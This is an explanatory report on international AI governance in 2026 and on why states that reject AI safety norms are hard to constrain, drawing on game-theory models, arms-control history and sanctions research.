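# Why states that ignore shared AI safety norms are hard to constrain, and whether regime collapse or the spread of technology changes that

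## What AI safety norms do governments share, and which governments stand outside them?

An AI safety norm is an expectation, shared among governments, about how people should build or use artificial intelligence, whether or not a binding treaty contains it. Governments have stated many such norms since 2023, some for civilian AI and some for weapons. No international body can compel a government to accept a norm, follow it or stay in it. This matters most for the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A norm that neither country accepted would not cover roughly nine-tenths of that computing power.

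### The forms a norm can take

Governments increasingly expect one another to guard against the most catastrophic risks of advanced AI, although no common text makes this norm an obligation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy infers the norm, in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from what individual governments have done. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance. The inference seems fair, but acting alike doesn't commit these governments to one another, so any of them can stop.

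A political declaration states an expectation but doesn't legally bind the governments that sign it. The best-known one for AI is the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Both the United States and China signed it, as the think tank CNAS (2024) noted in looking for areas where the two could cooperate.

A treaty creates a legal duty, but only for states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. Parties must keep the AI systems it covers consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on how they do so. The convention does not cover national defence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists it among about a dozen official efforts and reports that researchers commonly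 criticize many of them for relying on voluntary commitments or very broad principles.

Some domestic laws also have effects abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training compute. The European Commission can fine the provider of such a model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American or Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe therefore risks a fine, but its government does not, because the Act binds companies and exempts AI that states use solely for military or national security purposes. Tanner and colleagues record that in summer 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

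### The position in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in the last week of September 2026. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI, not just AI that surpasses people.) China's state news agency reported the same two outcomes in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) but kept the term AI. According to Fudan University, the two countries' leaders had already agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024.

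The channel would let either government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. The two also plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), writing for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government could probably break such an arrangement only by keeping quiet about an accident, which the other side would then have to learn of some other way.

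The two leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the Reuters report of the interview, published in AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any military decision but might well comply with a rule about major operations. Bessent also did not explain what "involved" means. It could describe an officer who approves each strike, or one who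 approved the whole campaign a week earlier.

In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that this account includes no specific safety mechanism. The details of the Shenzhen understanding therefore come from one American official's television interview. They may still be accurate, and leaders do sometimes keep their word to each other, but if Washington and Beijing later disagree about what they settled, neither will have a document to point to.

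On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. This does not contradict the understanding Bessent described, because a private undertaking between two presidents sets up no regulator. It suggests that Washington is willing to accept norms of that kind.

Meanwhile, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, were holding their review conference in Geneva. They were considering whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and later reports put the number above 100. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium,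 Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a treaty negotiated within a year.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons did not produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that on 21 November the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian's report stresses Russia's objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both name the United States alongside Russia. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills,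 2026) adds Israel. After 13 years of discussion, the decision does start the drafting of rules, with a deadline of 2028. But the next text will also need consensus, so the same states could block it.

Any of these arrangements raises questions of verification, meaning how others would find out whether a state is keeping a rule, and enforcement, meaning how they would change what a state gains or loses by breaking it.

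| Arrangement | Text | Inspection | Penalty for a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Separate statements from each side | None announced | None |
| Shenzhen understanding on humans in military decisions (November 2026) | None published; one official's account | None | None |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | A mandate to draft; no rules yet | None | None |
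| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes, non-binding | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, binding on states that ratify | None; states report on themselves | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, binding on companies | The Commission can evaluate models | None for foreign governments; fines for companies |

The enforcement gap is the distance between what a norm calls for and what others can or will do to a government that breaks it. For the three arrangements of autumn 2026, this gap is about as wide as it could be, though partly because they call for so little.

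Governments have other places to talk about AI. All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, which has a mandate for only one more session. Twenty-nine countries signed up that month to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a non-binding declaration about supply chains with 24 signatories. These bodies deal largely with access, growth and trade, and a government can join one without accepting any limit on what it builds. That may suit most governments. In the written consultations before the UN dialogue, Tanner and colleagues report, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

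### Staying out, cheating and leaving

A non-compliant state is one that never accepted a norm, accepted it but breaks it, or accepted it and then withdrew. These cases call for different responses.

Russia and the United States have never accepted a binding rule on autonomous weapons, and if Mills is right, neither has Israel. Similarly, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When a government has never agreed to a rule, others may dislike what it does, but they cannot accuse it of breaking a promise.

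A government can only cheat on a rule that is clear enough to break. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years afterwards. It is hard to name a government that has cheated on an AI safety norm in this way, probably because nobody has yet set a precise limit. Most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate models above some amount of training compute, but the thresholds in those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also need regular updating, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute.

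North Korea, the standard case of withdrawal, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nearest case in AI is the United States. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but in February 2025 both it and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. At the next summit, held in India in 2026, the United States explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Its domestic policy moved the same way. An order by President Biden had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the one signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States has not formally renounced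 Bletchley, and a political declaration has no exit procedure, so it is probably fairer to say that the country drifted away than that it withdrew.

These cases suggest that states are non-compliant with particular norms rather than with AI safety norms in general. The same government can follow one rule scrupulously and refuse another.

### Democracies refuse too

A regime is the group that rules a state and the rules by which it holds power. (International lawyers also use the word for a body of treaties.) An autocracy is a regime whose rulers the people cannot remove through free and fair elections. China and Russia fit that description, but the United States does not. For example, Trump's Republican Party suffered losses in the midterm elections shortly before he arrived in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

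The governments that refuse shared AI safety norms include democracies as well as autocracies. In Shenzhen, the leader of an autocracy argued for coordination on AI safety, while the leader of a democracy spoke against global rules. In Geneva, Russia and the United States resisted the same treaty. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit but declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration 15 months later.

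Xi has called for shared rules, but his appeals have not yet required China to give anything up, and Beijing has not offered to let foreign inspectors examine its models or data centres. An autocracy can benefit from praising a norm when nobody can check whether it complies. Still, if democracies also refuse shared norms, autocracy cannot explain every refusal.

### Two hopes

People who have lost hope in enforcement sometimes trust technology instead, often under the name "technology diffusion", which covers two separate things. Capability diffusion is the spread of the means to build or run powerful AI among states and groups, for example through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Citizen access is the spread of tools such as phones, satellite internet or personal AI among a country's people. The two can have opposite effects, since an interior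 ministry can download the same model as a dissident.

Some people hope that the spread of technology will weaken the autocracies that refuse these norms. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed a version of this hope about AI. Much of its appeal comes from an older idea called the dictator's dilemma, in which an autocrat must either admit information technology and risk losing control or shut it out and fall behind economically. The main reason to doubt it is digital repression, the use of surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and online manipulation to keep a regime in power.

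The other hope is that a state would comply with the norms if its regime collapsed. A regime collapses when its ruling group loses power and its way of ruling ends too. Replacing the leader within the same system is not regime collapse. The break-up of a state is also different, although the Soviet Union went through both collapse and break-up in 1991.

Technology could produce compliance by this route only if it helped bring the regime down and the successors then accepted a rule that their predecessors had refused. These two hopes are often treated as one, but successors could accept the rule even if technology played no part in the regime's fall, because regimes also fall through wars, coups and quarrels among the rulers. Even if both hopes were met, that would leave out the United States, where voters can replace the government at regular intervals and the next one may or may not want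 the rule.

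## Why is it hard to make a government keep a rule it rejects?

No authority stands above governments, so a rule among them lasts only as long as each expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Political scientists usually study this problem with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both cheat than when neither does. Repeating the game can discourage cheating, because a player who cheats in one round can expect the other to cheat in the next. According to Dai, a political scientist, this one model has largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own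 if it attacks.

### How long a cheater can go unanswered

Suppose that two states agree to limit some kind of AI, and that time passes in equal periods. In each period a state receives one of four payoffs:

- R, the reward, if both states keep the rule
- T, the temptation, if it cheats while the other still keeps the rule
- P, the punishment, once both have stopped keeping the rule
- S, the "sucker's payoff", if it keeps the rule while the other cheats

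T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for 90% of the same payoff today. L is the number of periods a cheater collects T before the other state notices and responds.

Suppose also that the states rely on the harshest simple threat, which game theorists call a "grim trigger": after one detected breach, neither ever cooperates again. A state that always keeps the rule receives R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheater receives T for L periods and P for ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^L) + δ^L P]/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + δ^L P, or, after rearranging:

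**δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

On the right side, T − R is what a cheater gains in each period before the response, and T − P is how much its payoff falls when the response comes. The left side shrinks as the delay grows. Fearon derives an equivalent condition for a game in continuous time.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. A delay of six periods gives 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so the rule survives. A delay of seven gives about 0.48, so the rule fails. Keeping the rule is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth about 28.7 with a six-period delay and about 30.9 with a seven-period delay.

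| Case | T | R | P | δ | δ^L must be at least | Longest delay the rule survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Bigger prize for cheating | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1 period |
| Harsher punishment | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| Agreement worth little | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 period |
| Less patient government | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 3 periods |

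Nobody can measure a government's payoffs on a scale like this, and a period could be a month or a year. The numbers are useful mainly for seeing which changes matter a lot.

In AI, a bigger prize might be a model that finds weaknesses in a rival's military networks, or one that greatly speeds up a country's research. At T = 20, the rule fails with a delay of only two periods. Cutting the delay from six periods to two would be a major success for inspectors by most standards, but the state would still gain by cheating.

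A punished payoff of 1 means that everyone goes back to building what they like. To lower it to −1, others must also harm the cheater, for example by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. The rule then holds even with a delay of ten periods, which leaves more time for verification.

The value of the agreement, R, depends partly on what a government believes. One that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated gets little from a shared limit, so R is barely above P, and almost any delay makes cheating worthwhile. Such beliefs can change quickly, especially when an election brings in a new government. An approaching election could also make a government impatient, as could fear of a coup.

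S is the victim's payoff, so it doesn't appear in the condition. It matters earlier, when a government decides whether to join. If being cheated for six periods would be ruinous, a cautious government may refuse a rule that the other side would have kept.

### States that never joined, and states that leave

All of this assumes that the state has some cooperation to lose, and a state that never accepted the rule may have none. If the others limit their AI regardless, the outsider collects T = 5 in every period indefinitely, whereas joining would bring it only 3. The others could threaten to drop the limit themselves, but doing so would lower their own payoff from 3 to 1 as well as the outsider's from 5 to 1. Their alternative is to withhold something worth at least 2 units a period to the outsider.

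Whether they can do so depends on the kind of benefit. Governments can withhold chips, market access, test results and warnings about incidents. They can't withhold a lower risk of a worldwide AI accident, which an outsider enjoys along with everyone else. Treaties have sometimes included benefits of the first kind on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to sell certain industrially important chemicals to states that stay outside, as Roberts (2001) notes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

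A state that withdraws openly gives notice, so the others can respond almost at once, and it gains little or nothing from breaking the rule while they still follow it. It therefore has reason to leave only if it would now rather have no rule at all, or if it used its years of membership to prepare, as many governments suspected North Korea of doing.

### After detection

The risk of detection will not stop a government from breaking an agreement unless the government also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), when the superpowers were discussing a nuclear test ban. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the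 situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé returned to the problem in a 1961 article in Foreign Affairs, which Roberts quotes at length. He thought world opinion was weak largely because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more. Restoring the military balance would not deter much either, because the cheater would gain if nobody caught it and be no worse off if somebody did: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé concluded that governments had to be visibly ready both to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race.

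In the game, restoration returns the cheater to a payoff of P = 1, while Iklé wanted a payoff closer to −1. His phrase "tails we're even" is slightly too pessimistic, because a cheater that valued the agreement loses something when it ends. But the phrase is about right for governments that never valued the agreement much, and those governments are the most likely to cheat.

The threat of a grim trigger is also hard to believe. Under permanent punishment, the injured state would lose 2 units a period, just as the cheater would. After a while both would gain by resuming cooperation, and a cheater who foresees this has less to fear. The problem gets worse with many punishers. Suppose that ten governments would each gain 5 units if sanctions worked, that each gives up 3 to take part, and that each participant raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. If all ten join, each gains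 2 overall. But joining raises a government's own expected gain from sanctions by only half a unit, which is less than the 3 it gives up, so each prefers to let the others do it. They could agree to punish the shirkers as well, but whoever did the punishing would again have to give something up.

Roberts adds that a breach rarely threatens everyone equally. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states took little interest in restoring Iraq's. AI may be somewhat different if an accident in one country could harm all the others. But most states would probably still take little interest in a secret military system that threatens only two neighbours.

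Trade further divides the countries that could punish an offender. A country whose exporters depend on the offender's market loses far more by joining sanctions than one that hardly trades with the offender, and if it stays out, it may gain the business that the others give up. Some governments also keep penalties light because they expect to break the rule themselves one day. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe this in trade policy. Leaders know that a recession might make protectionism irresistible, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still break the rule when they feel they must.

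The UN Security Council could in principle overcome much of this, because it can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Roberts describes it as the court of last resort for the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution to protect themselves, a friend or a trading partner. The Council therefore cannot act against the states with the most computing power, or against some of those that resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, and no other body could order the rest of the world to do so.

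### Do states mostly break rules on purpose?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that deliberate treaty breaches are fairly rare. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove or disprove this statistically. It is unclear, for example, how to count Iraq's respect for the Turkish border against its invasion of Kuwait. They give three reasons for their assumption: recalculating every commitment takes a lot of resources, states help write the treaties they sign, and officials generally feel bound by law. They also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, whose survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations identified only forty interesting cases in which keeping an inconvenient commitment was seriously in doubt.

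When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguity, incapacity or the time that social and economic change takes. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of each country. The Soviet Union put some about 400 kilometres from its border, where it was debatable whether they were on the periphery. When the United States did not react, the Soviet Union built another at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States also tested the limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised not to conceal such things from Soviet satellites.

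A government's inability to comply matters most when a treaty regulates private behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a government that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to regulate power stations and drivers. AI safety norms include both kinds of rule. A government can keep its own missiles under human control by giving orders, but to enforce a limit on training compute it would have to find and supervise every company with enough chips to exceed it. Some governments would struggle to do that even if they wanted to.

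If this diagnosis is right, governments should write clearer rules, help one another carry them out and settle disputes by talking. Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties but doubt that this means much. They compare these states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than orchestras in a rival district that kept its music funding. The orchestra may be playing easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those that they expect members to break.

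On this view, the important thing about a treaty is its depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one calculation, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without an agreement, and each has a discount factor of 0.95. A threat to suspend the agreement for two periods can sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Even a threat to suspend it forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

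Much of the record of arms control fits this argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40% and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, roughly what both superpowers had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its members, and they cheated more. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding to some they knew about or suspected, much as Iklé would have expected.

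Both sides of the debate cite oil tankers as evidence. Until 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required special ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. A missing tank is easier to see than a discharge at night, so transparency clearly helped. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The penalty worked because it fell on a company that wanted to enter a foreign port. The EU's AI Act can pressure developers in the same way, but not their governments.

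Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument about states that refuse a rule. Clearer drafting and technical help are useful only to a government that wants to comply. For the same reason, the arrangements of autumn 2026 should offer little comfort. It will be welcome if Washington and Beijing keep their incident channel open for years, but that will be little evidence of whether either would obey a cap on its most powerful models.

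Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined, particularly in trade. This bears on whether the spread of technology or regime collapse could make states easier to constrain. But Downs and colleagues don't think policymakers know how to bring about such changes on purpose, and such changes can also reduce cooperation. For instance, the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons weakened efforts to stop their spread.

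### Why a long future makes agreement harder

Under the condition above, a rule can survive a longer delay when a government cares more about the future. Fearon accepts this but points out that governments must first agree on which rule to have. A limit on AI could take many forms, and each would suit some countries better than others. If the rule will last for decades, any disadvantage in it will too, which gives a government that cares about the future good reason to hold out for better terms.

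Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition between two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each waits for the other to give in. When neither knows how much the delay hurts the other, the expected wait in one version of the model is roughly 1 divided by the discount rate, or about ten years if the two governments discount the future by 10% a year and twenty if they discount it by 5%. These figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. In another version, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, and real negotiators can often compromise between the two deals.

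The state that suffers less without a deal can hold out longer, so it tends to get its way. In AI, that might be a country that is well ahead and expects to stay there, or one whose government worries less about accidents. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce, because the state that got the worse terms has less to lose by cheating.

Governments don't bargain seriously when they expect that nobody could enforce the result. Fearon predicts that in that case they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate. The Shenzhen understanding on humans in military decisions looks a lot like a vague agreement of this kind, because it has no published text and doesn't define "involved". Still, it was only a day old when it became public, and vague agreements sometimes lead to precise ones.

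### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments often refuse to let in inspectors, even though inspections might solve most of these problems. If L were close to zero, a cheater would gain almost nothing before the response came. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an inspector who can tell whether a base contains forbidden weapons usually also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack with what it has learned than keep the deal. When one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both are sincere.

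Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office ran his bodyguard. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. By then Iraq had none, although it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

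Democracies have been just as wary. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties avoided this problem because a few spies could detect a battleship under construction. Spies could not measure small excesses of tonnage, but governments considered those tolerable. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. At one production site, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

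Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, and for sites that hold other secrets. Most of these problems apply to AI. A large data centre is easy to find, but it looks the same from outside whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to recommend films. An inspector who could examine the computations might also see trade secrets, intelligence work or a model's trained parameters, which, unlike a missile, a thief could copy. Researchers are working on tools that, like the missile sensor, would confirm compliance without exposing the rest. Until such tools are good enough, a government can refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating, and others will find it hard to tell whether it is cheating.

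### Would a decisive lead end the game?

Some people think the logic of repeated play does not apply to AI. They argue that the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, and that nobody could then punish it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view in order to criticize it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking.) The paper models the supposed race as a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0, with the caveat that only the order of these numbers matters. These values give the same threshold of 0.5 as the starting case above, so if the game did repeat, cooperation could survive a delay of six periods.

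If cheating produces a decisive lead before the others respond, the game stops repeating. The cheater then never receives P, so no threat about the future can deter it. If the others respond first, the ordinary condition still applies. Whether the claim is correct therefore depends on which comes first.

Even a small chance of a decisive lead can make a government break the rule. With the starting numbers, the rule would normally survive easily if the others needed three periods to respond. But suppose that by then a government that cheats might have a decisive lead worth 20 units in every later period. The rule fails once the government believes its chance of that lead is at least about 7%, even if the true chance is lower.

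Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. If it could not, the losers might eventually catch up, and they could still punish it together. A state that seemed close to complete dominance might also provoke a preventive war, and that risk makes seeking dominance less attractive and the world more dangerous.

More surprisingly, Coe and Vaynman's model shows that a deal can hold even if one state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly, provided that monitoring is good enough and reveals no other secrets. If the other state sees the breach at once, both are in the same position as they would have been without a deal, but have saved the money they would have spent on racing until then. The deal may have to offer generous terms to the state with the better chance of winning, since it gives up more by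 holding back. By this reasoning, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the speed of AI progress. For AI, the condition least likely to be met is that monitoring reveals no other secrets.

Cooperation could also unravel backwards from the last round. If both sides know when the decisive moment will come, neither has a reason to cooperate just before it, so neither has a reason to cooperate just before that, and so on back to the present. Fearon gives this little weight because the effect can disappear if the players don't share knowledge of which round is the last. Nobody knows which AI model, if any, would be decisive. But an uncertain end still makes the future count for less. If each period carries a 10% chance that the game will end, a discount factor of 0.9 falls in effect to 0.81, and a rule that could survive a delay of six periods can survive only three.

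## How well have sanctions and force worked against states that broke weapons rules?

No government has yet punished another for breaking an AI safety norm, so evidence about punishment has to come from other fields, mainly nuclear weapons. Besides ending cooperation, governments can punish a cheater in two main ways. They can impose sanctions, which cut a country off from trade, aid or finance, or they can use force.

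### One success in three, or one in seventeen?

The best-known dataset on sanctions, from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000. The book divides these into 204 attempts, because some episodes had more than one target, goal or phase. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each attempt from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions helped. They counted an attempt as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, and 70 attempts (34%) met that standard. A 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a partly achieved aim, and Hufbauer calls the standards "tolerant" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

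Sanctions worked about half the time when the aim was limited, such as the release of a political prisoner, but only about 30% of the time when the aim was to weaken a rival's armed forces or bring about another major policy change. They succeeded in 46% of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms and 19% where they had been hostile. In seven of the nine successes against hostile countries, the sanctioning side also used or threatened force. Democracies gave in more often (47%) than autocracies (28%), although the study's fuller statistical analysis only modestly supports that difference.

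Pape (1997), a political scientist, re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, he credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more likely. In 18 cases force was the more likely explanation, including the defeat of Germany and Japan in the Second World War and Britain's recapture of the Falkland Islands. In eight others the target made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary commercial disputes, and three were unclear.

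Pape was left with five successes. Three were minor, including Canada's agreement not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. The other two concerned arms. Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China, and South Korea cancelled a plant that could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. After removing double counts and cases that did not belong in the dataset, Pape put the success rate at 5 in 85, or about 6%.

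Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they could have succeeded without force. A government that can also threaten force may not care whether the sanctions or the threat made the target give in. But the United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, and nobody is likely to bomb a nuclear-armed state over an AI safety norm. Pape's lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to how well sanctions would work against them.

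The two studies also differ on whether sanctions work better when they do more economic damage. In the larger one, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income and failed ones 1.6%, leaving out Iraq as an extreme case. Pape found no statistically significant link between economic damage and success. He thought that rulers under sanctions could usually appeal to nationalism, find substitutes for missing goods and shift the losses onto people with little power. In white-ruled Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell under sanctions while white living standards rose.

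Pape's most striking example is Iraq, which lost 48% of its national income for over five years without giving in. But it turned out that Iraq no longer had the forbidden weapons by the later 1990s, so it had largely met the main demand while appearing to defy it. Sanctions probably contributed, along with the 1991 war and the inspectors, but nobody can say how much.

### The programmes that never began

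Neither count can include governments that gave up on a weapon before anyone had to threaten them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this hides most of what sanctions have achieved against nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. Governments that depended on the United States for trade and protection had much to lose, so few of them started a weapons programme after that. The ones that did were mostly isolated already, and sanctions did not stop them. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the recorded cases are not a fair sample because the threat has already deterred the governments that were easiest to stop.

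Suppose that 20 governments would each gain 10 units from a forbidden weapon. American sanctions would take 15 units from each of the 16 governments that depend on the United States, but only 3 from each of the four with few ties to it. If nobody expects sanctions, all 20 start a programme. If everybody expects them, the 16 don't start, because each would lose 5 overall. The other four would still gain 7, so they start and continue under sanctions. Suppose instead that two of the 16 doubt the threat. They start programmes, then stop when they find out that it was serious.

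| | No sanctions | Everyone expects sanctions | Two dependent governments doubt the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that start | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Governments that stop under sanctions | None | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Apparent success rate | None to measure | 0% | 33% |
| Programmes prevented or stopped | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The policy works equally well in the last two columns, but its apparent success rate is 0% in one and 33% in the other. That rate depends largely on how many governments misjudged the threat, as real governments sometimes do. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a believable threat can stop a programme already under way, provided the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

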